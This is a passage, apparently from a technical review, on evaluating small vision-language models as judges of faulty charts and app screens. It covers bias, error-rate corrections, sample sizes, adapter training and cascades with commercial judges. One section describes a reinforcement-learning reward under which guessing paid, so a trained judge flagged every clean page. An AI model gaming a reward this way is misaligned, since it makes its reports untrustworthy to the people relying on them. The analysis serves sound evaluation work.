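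The table shows how often some of them picked the same answer as GPT-4o, averaged over three sets of questions and captions. For the two bias scores, lower is better. The last column comes from a separate test on 400 charts. For each chart, people wrote one answer that followed detailed instructions and one that ignored them, so the right choice was certain.

| Small model | Agreement with GPT-4o | Replies in the required format | Position bias | Length bias | Correct when the answer was certain |
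|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 76% | 99.7% | 39.6 | 76.4 | 45.5% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 72% | 98.9% | 77.0 | 71.8 | 27.0% |
| XGen-MM (3.8 billion parameters) | 70% | 97.6% | 79.2 | 64.3 | 72.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67% | 98.6% | 35.8 | 21.5 | 87.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 60% | 98.9% | 42.5 | 21.9 | 93.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 28% | 78.9% | 71.9 | 55.1 | 13.5% |
| Idefics-9B | 22% | 35.0% | | | 20.5% |
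| ChartGemma-3B | 0% | 0.0% | | | 0.0% |

LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with GPT-4o most often but did worse than a coin toss on a test where the right answer was certain. mPLUG-Owl3-7B got 93.5% right on that test, even though it agreed with GPT-4o less often. The two tests measure different skills, and LLaVA-Critic-7B may never have been trained to check whether an answer follows instructions. Even so, its high agreement with GPT-4o did not reveal this weakness.

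The lowest agreement figures are mostly due to formatting problems. Laskar and colleagues counted an unreadable reply as a wrong choice, so ChartGemma's 0% doesn't measure its judgement. Idefics-9B gave a readable reply about a third of the time, and roughly 60% of those replies agreed with the reference. For scores from 1 to 5, an unreadable reply counted as an error of 5 points, even though the largest possible difference between two scores is 4.

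All the models tested for position bias sometimes changed their choice when the two answers were swapped, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so least. When LLaVA-Critic-7B disagreed with the reference, it tended to prefer the longer answer.

The reference judges were not very accurate either. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4o's scores differed from those of two human annotators by 0.93 points on average, and LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81. The large models' scores were closer to LLaVA-Critic-7B's than to the annotators', differing from the smaller model's by only about half a point.

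*A Decade of PhotoMappers* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also used a model as the reference, but experts checked part of that model's work. The models assessed 30 clues, such as road width and building shape, to decide whether a disaster photo matched other pictures of the same place. InternVL3-8B gave the same score as the reference model, Qwen3.8-Max, 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

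Two experts reviewed a tenth of the reference scores, and each agreed with about 96% of them. They agreed with each other slightly less often, 93% of the time, which could mean that seeing the model's scores influenced them. The reference scores may also favour Qwen3.6-27B, which comes from the same family as the model that produced them.

Li and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

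weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts a two-step disagreement four times as much as a one-step disagreement. InternVL3-8B scored 0.30 overall and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.65. On clues about large structures such as water towers, InternVL3-8B had higher plain agreement than Qwen3.6-27B (58% compared with 50%) but lower kappa (0.15 compared with 0.21). Kappa is therefore more informative than plain agreement, but it still combines missed faults and false alarms in one number.

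### Agreement with people

Comparing a judge's scores with people's is better, but the average difference can hide the most important errors. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores with human scores for 5,717 answers about pictures. The judge scored answers 0.38 points too high on average, but it gave the worst answers, which people had scored 1, an average of about 2.7. If answers scoring below 3 were rejected, many of these would still pass.

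The judge's scores for answers about charts correlated at 0.51 with human scores, the highest of the 14 kinds of task. But to include the human score nine times out of ten, a range had to cover about three points on a scale that spans four. A judge can therefore rank answers fairly well even when its individual scores are too imprecise to be of much use.

Poor labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. LLaVA-Critic-7B matched the human score exactly in 32% of these cases, where each score came from one person. It matched exactly in 81% of cases on a set of image captions, where each score was averaged over at least three people. Captions may be easier to judge, so better labels probably explain only part of the difference.

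A judge's agreement with people can also be weakest on bad work, where the judge matters most. *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with a person's for data tables that other models had extracted from charts. The correlation was 0.86 for tables from the best model and 0.62 for tables from a weak one. The weak model's tables may all have been similarly bad, which would leave little to rank and could explain part of the drop. But GPT-4o was also slightly more lenient than the person on poor tables.

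### From flagged images to faulty images

The share of images that a judge flags can differ from the share that are faulty. Kondic and colleagues used Pixtral Large, a much larger open model, to remove bad charts from their training data. It flagged 36.5% of the charts. People who examined a random sample found problems in 14.9% of the charts before filtering and 5.9% afterwards.

These figures are enough to estimate the filter's error rates. Of 1,000 charts, about 149 would be faulty. The filter would pass 635, about 37 of them faulty, so it would catch about 112 faulty charts (a detection rate of about 75%) and discard about 253 good ones (a false alarm rate of about 30%). Some of those discarded charts may have real flaws too small to affect readability, since the filter's checklist was broader than the human standard.

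If a judge's detection rate D and false alarm rate F are already known, a simple formula estimates the true fault rate. The judge flags a share D of the faulty images and a share F of the clean ones, so

share flagged = true rate × D + (1 − true rate) × F.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (share flagged − F) / (D − F).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. Suppose Qwen3-VL-8B flags 10% of a new batch of copied charts. With the rates from Wu and colleagues' test, 35.9% detection and 6.4% false alarms, the estimate is

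(10% − 6.4%) / (35.9% − 6.4%) = 12.2%.

In a batch of 1,000 charts, about 122 would be faulty. The judge would catch 44 of them and wrongly flag 56 good ones. The share it flags is close to the true share of faulty charts only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

The correction becomes useless when D and F are close, because it divides by the difference between them. If D is 20% and F is 15%, flagging 16% of a batch gives an estimate of 20% faulty, and flagging 17% gives 40%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply when the two rates are this close. If D equals F, the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires D to be greater than F. Qwen3.5-9B does not meet this condition on real Android screens, where it flagged normal screens more often than faulty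 ones.

Even a usable judge can give a very uncertain estimate. Qwen3-VL-8B's false alarm rate of 6.4% comes from 10 errors on 156 good copies, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 11%. At 3%, the estimated share of faulty charts would be 21% instead of 12.2%. At 11%, the formula gives a negative number, so the batch might contain no faulty charts.

An error in F matters more than an error in D when faults are rare. In this example, raising F by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about three points, whereas raising D by one point lowers it by 0.4 points. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into clean images. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing a labelled set to minimise the margin of error.

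The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new batch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs had two comments written by people, so the study had to assume that the same rates held for pairs of that kind. Charts from a plotting program missing from the test set would raise the same problem.

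Alternatively, people can label a random sample of the new batch and use the judge's average error on that sample to correct its overall result. Suppose a judge flags 10% of 10,000 charts. In a random sample of 200, it flags 9%, but people find that 12% are faulty. The estimate for the whole batch is then 10% + (12% − 9%) = 13%. This avoids relying on old error rates, but each new batch needs its own labels.

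A batch with no flags is especially easy to misread. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a text judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and argues that when such a judge flags nothing, human labels are needed to put a limit on the true fault rate. That is right if the judge's detection rate on that batch is unknown. If the detection rate is known to be 20%, no flags on 1,000 images would suggest that at most about 1.5% are faulty.

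### How many test images are enough?

Suppose a judge passes all 60 clean images in a test. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of clean images on average would have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of doing the same. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false alarm rate is below about 5%.

In general, if a judge raises no false alarms on n clean images, the highest rate consistent with that result is about 3/n:

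| Clean images, none flagged | False alarm rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If 5% of images are faulty and a judge catches half of them, about 72% of its reports are correct if it wrongly flags 1% of clean images, but only about 34% are correct if it wrongly flags 5%. A test with 60 clean images is too small to distinguish between these two false alarm rates.

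Detection rates are just as uncertain. If a judge catches 24 of 30 overlapping labels, its true detection rate for that fault could be from about 61% to 92%. Thirty examples are enough to show that a judge misses nearly all faults of one kind, but too few to tell which of two fairly good judges is better.

These calculations assume that the images are independent. Sixty screens built from one template may all trigger the same false alarm or all avoid it, so testing all sixty reveals little more than testing a few. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by calculating its margins of error from resamples of whole papers, not single pairs of comments. A chart tester could resample whole templates in the same way.

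### Comparing judges at the same false alarm rate

Error rates change with the threshold, so a fair way to compare judges is to fix the false alarm rate and see how many faulty images each one catches. For a 5% limit, testers set each judge's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of clean images, then count the faulty images it flags.

*SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 600 AI-generated fakes, such as notices, receipts and dashboards, and 450 real images of similar kinds. The judge had to say whether each image was AI-generated and state its confidence from 0 to 1. The task differs from finding drawing faults, but it shows how much a fixed limit can change the results.

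| Judge | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Fakes flagged at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (slightly larger) | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (larger) | 14.2% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o (commercial) | 20.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5V Turbo (commercial) | 59.7% | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (commercial) | 55.3% | 2.2% | 55.3% |
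| Claude Opus 4.6 (commercial) | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |

Llama-3.2-11B has the highest detection rate before the limit applies, but its rate drops to zero afterwards. Both small models' rates also drop to zero, which is less surprising because they flagged real images more often than fakes. The task is hard for people too. A majority vote of five students caught 63% of the fakes but flagged 27% of the real images.

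GPT-4o's zero is more puzzling, because the model flagged fakes about twice as often as real images. One possible reason is that models tend to state their confidence as one of a few round values, such as 0.95. If more than 5% of the real images share the highest value, any threshold low enough to flag an image will flag too many real ones to stay within the limit. Confidence calculated from token probabilities takes more distinct values and might avoid this problem.

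The last column is biased in two ways. If a judge already flagged no more than 5% of the real images, Yang and colleagues kept its original result, although a lower threshold might have caught more fakes within that limit. For the other judges, they chose the best threshold using the same images they used for scoring, so the results look slightly better than they would on new images.

### Choosing the best of several rules

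The same bias grows when testers try many prompts or thresholds and report the best. Suppose ten prompts all have a true false alarm rate of 8%. On 60 clean images, each prompt has about a 4% chance of producing at most one false alarm. If their errors are independent, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the ten will do so. The tester would then report a false alarm rate of 1.7% or less for a prompt that is no better than the others. Different prompts usually make errors on some of the same images, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

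Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, analyse a seller's claim that some confidence rule from a fixed list lets a judge handle at least a certain share of the cases while keeping its errors below a limit. To refute this claim, an auditor has to show that every rule on the list fails, because if only one is shown to fail, the seller can point to another.

When the rules accept up to K separate ranges of confidence, the number of labelled cases needed is roughly proportional to

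K × (1 − κ) / (κ × γ²),

where κ is the smallest share of cases the judge must handle, and γ is how far even the best rule exceeds the error limit. The result holds for large K and small γ, up to logarithmic factors. Halving γ quadruples the number of cases. Requiring the judge to handle more of the cases makes the audit easier, because a rule then has less room to skip the cases that happen to contain errors.

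Cieślak and Czyżewski also examined real judges, using Kumar and colleagues' data for LLaVA-Critic-7B and two larger models. They fixed six confidence rules in advance, then looked for error limits that no rule met on the data as a whole, even though the data could still look like a mixture of situations in which some rule met the limit. They found such limits in every split of the data. Of 30 limits chosen on one part of the data, 28 had the same property on a part not used to choose them. On the captions with several human scores, only 3 of 10 did, so how often this happens depends heavily on the data.

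A user choosing a rule for their own judge can compare as many rules as they like on one set of images, pick one, and measure its error rates once on a second set. If they change the rule after seeing those error rates, they need a third set.

### A test protocol

The following plan is for a program whose images are faulty about 5% of the time. The numbers would change with the fault rate and how serious mistakes are.

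1. Decide what counts as a fault, what will happen to flagged images, and which error rates are acceptable. For example, a user might want to catch at least 60% of faults and have at least half of the reports be right. At a fault rate of 5%, the false alarm rate then has to be below about 3.2%.

2. Draw a random sample of 320 images from the program's normal output. Two people should label each one without seeing the judge's verdict, then settle their disagreements. This should give about 304 clean images and 16 with real faults.

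3. Make 200 more faulty images by injecting faults, such as 40 of each of five kinds, because 16 real faults are too few to measure a detection rate. Check by eye that each fault is visible. Add 60 hard negatives, such as pages where every label has the same unusual spacing.

4. Build a separate, smaller set in the same way for choosing the prompt, threshold and reasoning setting. Images from the same template or data table should all go into the same set.

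5. Fix everything that could change a verdict, including the model revision, prompt, image size and threshold. Decide how to count unreadable replies. If the program will send those images to a person, they count as flagged, and if it will accept them, they count as passed.

6. Run the final test once. With 300 clean images, the judge can raise at most four false alarms if the user wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3.2%. A judge with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about four times in five. Catching 134 of the 200 injected faults is enough to show, with the same confidence, that the judge catches at least 60% of faults like these.

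7. Report the counts as well as the percentages, with separate results for each kind of fault, the real faults, the hard negatives and the unreadable replies. If the judge catches most injected faults but only 4 of the 16 real ones, the injected faults are probably too easy or of the wrong kinds.

8. Once the judge is in use, keep labelling random samples of both flagged and passed images. Suppose it flags 800 of 10,000 images, and people find faults in 30 of 100 flagged images and 2 of 100 passed ones. That suggests about 240 faults caught and 184 missed, a detection rate of 57%. But 2 in 100 is so uncertain that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 92%, so most of the labelling should go into passed images. Repeat the full test, with new images, whenever the model, the prompt or the program that draws the images changes.

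## Can training, a threshold or a second judge make a small model good enough?

Users can train a small model, have it flag a fault only when its confidence is very high, or have a stronger judge check what it flags. Sun and colleagues tried all three with Qwen3.5-9B. Their trained version, ProofJudge, scored an F1 of 0.48 on the phone-screen test, compared with 0.04 for the original model and 0.37 for Gemini 4 Argon, the best commercial judge. But ProofJudge still misses most style faults, and its false alarm rate is much higher on screenshots from another collection.

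### Training on known faults

Sun and colleagues injected faults into a separate set of training pages and trained the model to write out the exact labels, which give a verdict and, for each fault, a box, the kind of fault and a short reason. The training set has 17,285 examples, and 42% of them are clean, so the model gets many examples where the right answer is to report nothing. Another 2,711 examples have two to four faults each. In each of 591 pairs, one page is clean but has a deliberate difference, such as a highlighted tab, and the other has a real fault in the same element.

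Retraining all nine billion parameters would take a lot of memory. Instead, the team trained a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the weight matrices of the language model. If W is an original matrix, the adapted model uses

W + (α / r) × B × A,

where A has r rows, B has r columns and α sets the strength of the correction. The number r is the adapter's rank. As *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) explains, W stays fixed and training changes only A and B. ProofJudge's adapter has rank 128. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A and B then hold about 1 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A higher rank allows a more complex correction but leaves more numbers to train.

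Training left the vision encoder unchanged, so ProofJudge's improvement must come from better use of the information the encoder already supplied, including better judgement about when to flag nothing. In an earlier experiment on a harder task, training the encoder as well didn't help. F1 was 0.19 with encoder training and 0.21 without it.

Chance also affects the result. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed had F1 scores up to 0.04 apart on the validation screens, which were kept separate for choosing settings. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model twice and averaged the two corrections.

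Finally, the team added a threshold, so ProofJudge reports faults only if it gives the verdict "clean" a probability below 0.01099. If that probability is 0.03, ProofJudge reports nothing, even though it rates the page about 97% likely to be faulty. The team chose the threshold on the validation screens, picking the one with the highest F1 among those that met their 15% limit on false alarms.

### What the threshold adds

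| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B as released | 83% | 89% | 21% | 33% | 2% | 0.04 |
| ProofJudge without the threshold | 25% | 58% | | | | 0.46 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (commercial) | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |

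Training accounts for nearly all of the gain in F1. The threshold adds only 0.02, but it cuts the share of clean generated screens flagged as faulty from 58% to 9%, a difference a designer would notice at once. The F1 gain is small because more than three quarters of the test screens are faulty and the threshold also discards some correct reports.

A threshold can't replace training, because it works only if the model gives faulty pages higher fault scores than clean ones. An earlier version of ProofJudge scored a faulty page higher than a clean generated one only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Any threshold strict enough to curb its false reports would also have removed many correct ones.

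ProofJudge flags 42% of all test pages, which works out to about half of the faulty ones. It boxes the right element on about 40% of them. At these rates, in a batch of 1,000 generated pages with 100 faulty ones, it would catch about 51 of the faulty pages and wrongly flag about 81 others. That is half as many false alarms as Argon would raise, but most of ProofJudge's flags would still be wrong.

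Its lead over Argon is also less certain than it looks in the table. On the first 576 pages of the test, both judges have an F1 of 0.31. Sun and colleagues also scored seven related versions on the full test and knew those scores when they chose which one to present. One version, which combined four training runs by vote, had a higher F1, but they passed over it partly because it flagged too many clean pages in some other tests.

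### Faults it still misses

| Fault or page | ProofJudge | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Different colour | 41% | 50% |
| Different surface material | 44% | 45% |
| Different corner radius | 41% | 53% |
| Component from another design system | 20% | 43% |
| Wrong icon | 5% | 8% |
| Text cut short although there is room | 96% | 81% |
| Word broken in the middle | 94% | 86% |
| Letter spacing wider than in similar labels | 46% | 41% |
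| One word or character alone on the last line | 14% | 22% |
| Letters touch | 5% | 17% |
| Lines touch | 5% | 60% |
| **Clean text pages flagged** | 15% | 32% |
| **Hard negatives flagged** | 13% | 56% |

The icon result looks worse than it is because it includes the 43 icons that look normal on their page. But even among the 19 that were visibly out of place, ProofJudge found only 3. Its misses on touching letters can't be explained this way, because anyone who looks closely can see that the letters touch.

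ProofJudge seems to have learned to compare similar elements. It finds almost half of the labels with unusually wide spacing, but when all the labels on a page have that spacing (the hard negatives), it flags the page no more often than an ordinary clean page.

Some of the training faults may have been too easy. A colour fault in the training set typically changes about a third of the pixels in a small element, while one in the test set changes a thin accent inside a large control, so training on harder examples might help. But replaced navigation bars look much the same in the training and test sets, and ProofJudge still finds few of them.

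### Adapter size and bad lessons

A larger adapter helped more than extra data did. On the full test, F1 rose from 0.40 at rank 16 to 0.45 at rank 64 and 0.48 at rank 128. On the validation screens, rank 256 did no better than 128. At rank 16, adding training screens or faulty examples made no more difference than changing the random seed. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that raising the rank beyond a task-dependent point can make a model worse on new data. Comparing several ranks on validation images is therefore worthwhile when training a judge.

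The choice of training examples can also ruin a judge. In one failed run, Sun and colleagues added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean. The model learned to treat real screenshots as clean and flagged none of the faulty Android screens in OwlEye. An earlier version had learned to associate generated pages with faults, because all its faulty examples were generated. It flagged 49% of clean generated screens but 4% of clean real ones. A training set needs both faulty and clean examples from each source of images.

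Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because the reward can make guessing worthwhile. In one version, the model lost c points for drawing a box on a clean page, s points for staying silent on a faulty page, and 0.05 points for boxing the wrong element. Suppose the model thinks a page is clean with probability p and has no idea where a fault might be. A guess saves s − 0.05 points if the page is faulty and costs c points if it is clean, so guessing pays when

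p < (s − 0.05) / (c + s − 0.05).

With c = 1 and s = 0.6, guessing raises the expected reward whenever p is below about 0.36. A model trained with these values flagged all 75 clean generated pages in an earlier test. With c = 1.5 and s = 0, a blind guess never raises the expected reward. That setting cut the share of clean pages flagged from 37% to 18%, but it also cut the share of general faults found from 57% to 40%. The final ProofJudge uses no reinforcement learning.

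### From made-up faults to real ones

On OwlEye's real screenshots, ProofJudge catches 71% of the faulty screens and flags 25% of the normal ones. Its accuracy is 73%, compared with 48% for the original model, 72% for the best untrained open model and 84% for Argon. The false alarm rate is surprisingly high, since ProofJudge flagged only 2% of the clean real screens in its own test. A threshold chosen on one collection of screens evidently doesn't guarantee the same false alarm rate on another.

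Another trained judge also does less well on real faults than on artificial ones. *RotDroid* (Qin and Jiang, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to compare an app screen in portrait and landscape and decide whether rotating the phone had broken anything. Software made the training faults by editing screenshots, for example by painting over a button. On 340 such pairs from apps outside the training set, training raised accuracy from 66% to 85%, while the commercial GPT-5.2 scored 71%. On 100 pairs from apps with real rotation bugs, training raised accuracy only from 63% to 70%.

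With 100 pairs, some of that smaller gain could be luck. The model may also have learned to spot signs of editing, which real bugs don't have. Even so, the judge was useful as part of a complete testing tool. In one trial on 48 apps, 300 of the 354 faults the tool reported were real. Many of its false alarms came from things that change by themselves, such as clocks and blinking cursors.

### Learning from people's ratings

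Although software can make a label overlap a bar, it can't easily decide how good a whole chart is. *VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected human ratings for 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. Three people rated each one from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including accuracy, readability and colour, and three experts reviewed the results.

The team trained several small models on 2,163 of the charts, using adapters and reinforcement learning. Most of the reward depended on how close each score was to the human one. An exact match earned 1 point, an error of half a point earned 0.37 and an error of a full point earned 0.14. The best trained model, VisJudge, started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are the results on 648 other charts:

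| Judge | Correlation with people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B as released | 0.341 | 0.847 |
| VisJudge | 0.687 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5 (commercial) | 0.428 | 0.553 |

Part of the gain comes from correcting a general tendency to rate charts too high. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave charts an average of 3.89, compared with 3.13 from people and 3.11 from VisJudge. Given how widely the ratings vary, a judge that always answered 3.13 would have an average error of about 0.57, much lower than the untrained model's and almost as low as GPT-5's. But such a judge couldn't rank charts at all, so the higher correlation is better evidence that training helped.

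VisJudge's scores correlate less with people's scores on dashboards (0.375) than on single charts (0.577). People also rated dashboards higher on average, so some of the overall correlation may come simply from VisJudge recognising dashboards and scoring them higher. The study measures agreement on scores, so it gives no detection or false alarm rates for particular faults.

The scores were still useful for improving charts. Xie and colleagues had seven models draw charts and revise them after feedback. Feedback from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the average quality by 2.4 points out of 100, while feedback from VisJudge raised it by 6.1 points. GPT-4o rated the charts' quality, so people might see a smaller or larger difference.

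### Learning from a larger model's verdicts

A larger model can label training data more cheaply than people can. Laskar and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro judge written answers and captions about charts, then trained Qwen2-VL-2B on 9,725 of those verdicts to make ChartJudge-2B. The new model still judges only text about charts. The team measured how often it agreed with two other large judges, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, on new sets of charts.

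| Measure | Qwen2-VL-2B | ChartJudge-2B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice between two answers to chart questions | 54.0% | 61.7% | 79.5% |
| Same choice between two captions on a chart's structure | 27.2% | 64.6% | 79.1% |
| Same choice between two captions on a chart's data | 3.0% | 52.3% | 77.1% |
| Replies in the required format | 78.9% | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Bias towards position or length (lower is better) | 63.5 | 79.5 | 58.0 |

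Training improved all three kinds of choice, though some of the gain probably comes from better formatting. But it made the judge's 1-to-5 scores for single answers less accurate on two of the three sets. The higher bias score is also a concern, because a judge can agree with its teacher more often while relying more on the length or position of an answer.

ChartJudge-2B's skill carried over to other charts but not to other kinds of images. On captions for images of molecules, it agreed with GPT-4o 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the original model. A team that trains a judge on charts should test it again before using it on maps or screens.

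Agreement also fell when one prompt covered more than one criterion. Laskar and colleagues trained another version on 2,827 verdicts covering both factual correctness and informativeness. Its agreement on pairs was 66% when each prompt covered one criterion and 47% when a prompt covered both. Some untrained models did even worse: Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 67% to 41%, and LLaVA-Critic-7B fell from 77% to zero because none of its replies had the required format. The smaller Qwen model sometimes labelled both of its verdicts "informativeness", so it gave no verdict on factual correctness. Using a separate prompt for each criterion avoids this problem but requires more model calls.

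### Adding a commercial judge

ProofJudge can also act as a first filter, so that a commercial model looks only at the pages it flags. Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-6.1 Sol:

| Measure | Sol checks every page | Sol checks only flagged pages |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 25% | 36% |
| Faults found | 37% | 28% |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Clean real screens flagged | 38% | 1% |
| Clean generated screens flagged | 36% | 4% |
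| Commercial calls per 1,000 pages | 1,000 | 416 |

The filter removes most false alarms because the two judges mostly flag different clean pages. They agree more often on real faults, so the filter keeps about three quarters of Sol's correct reports.

With Argon as the second judge, the cost falls from $4.42 to $1.88 per 1,000 pages, and the combination flags only 1% of clean real screens and 2% of clean generated ones. But F1 also falls, from 0.37 to 0.33, well below the 0.48 that ProofJudge scores on its own. Adding Argon is therefore worthwhile only if false alarms matter much more than missed faults. If only 10% of generated pages were faulty, ProofJudge would send Argon about 130 of every 1,000 pages, and the total cost would be about $0.62.

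Combining the two judges' reports finds 55% of the faults, compared with 40% for Argon alone, but it also flags 20% of clean real screens and 24% of clean generated ones.

A system can also keep the cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send the rest to a stronger judge. The evidence here comes from judges of text. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 92% to 100% of cases went to the stronger judge because the cheap one was so rarely reliable, and this saved almost nothing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports combinations that matched the best large judge at less than half its cost on most tests, though they seldom improved accuracy by much.

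### Reports that mislead a repair program

In Sun and colleagues' repair test, a judge either told GPT-6.1 Sol what to fix or only chose the pages for it to look at.

| Instructions to the repair program | Faults fixed | Clean pages changed | Cost per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every page, with no report | 95% | 12% | $80 |
| Fix what Argon reports | 55% | 15% | |
| Fix what ProofJudge reports | 25% | 0% | |
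| Check the pages Argon flags, with no report | 72% | 10% | $49 |
| Check the pages ProofJudge flags, with no report | 28% | 5% | $17 |

Argon's misplaced boxes led the repair program to miss many real faults. The program fixed many more when Argon only chose the pages. If a repair program can read the code, it may be better to tell it only that a page looks wrong.

ProofJudge's reports led to no changes on the 40 clean pages, though the true rate could be as high as about 7%. But they led to fixes for only 28% of the faults, which were all subtle style faults of the kind ProofJudge is bad at finding. The same number of repairs on randomly chosen pages would have fixed about 21%.

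### Labels and computing

| Method | Labels | Source of the labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofJudge | 17,285 examples | Software that makes faults in code | Two training runs on seven A100 GPUs, then about $0.04 per 1,000 screens |
| Qin and Jiang's rotation judge | 2,960 pairs for detection and 2,300 for naming and locating faults | Software that edits screenshots | Training on V100 GPUs, then one V100 in use |
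| VisJudge | 2,163 charts | Three raters per chart, with expert review | Training on four GPUs |
| ChartJudge-2B | 9,725 verdicts | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Training on two H100 GPUs, then a GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory at $0.30 to $0.50 an hour |
| Threshold | Separate faulty and clean images | Same as for the judge | Almost none |
| Argon after ProofJudge | None beyond ProofJudge's | | $1.88 per 1,000 screens |

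Training can be cheap. An earlier version of ProofJudge, with a rank-16 adapter and 7,822 examples, took 0.7 hours to train on eight GPUs, or about $11 at $2 per GPU-hour. The final version cost more because it used over twice as many examples, a larger adapter and two runs. Building the software that creates the faults and checking that the clean pages have none probably takes far more effort than the training run.

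Human ratings cost more per image. Xie and colleagues paid raters about $10 an hour, and each rater took 30 to 60 minutes to rate a batch of 15 charts. With three raters per chart, rating all 3,090 charts would have cost roughly $3,100 to $6,200 before platform fees and the experts' time. A team could start with fewer charts, since 42% of the total gain in correlation came between the 500th and the 1,000th training chart, and later charts added less.
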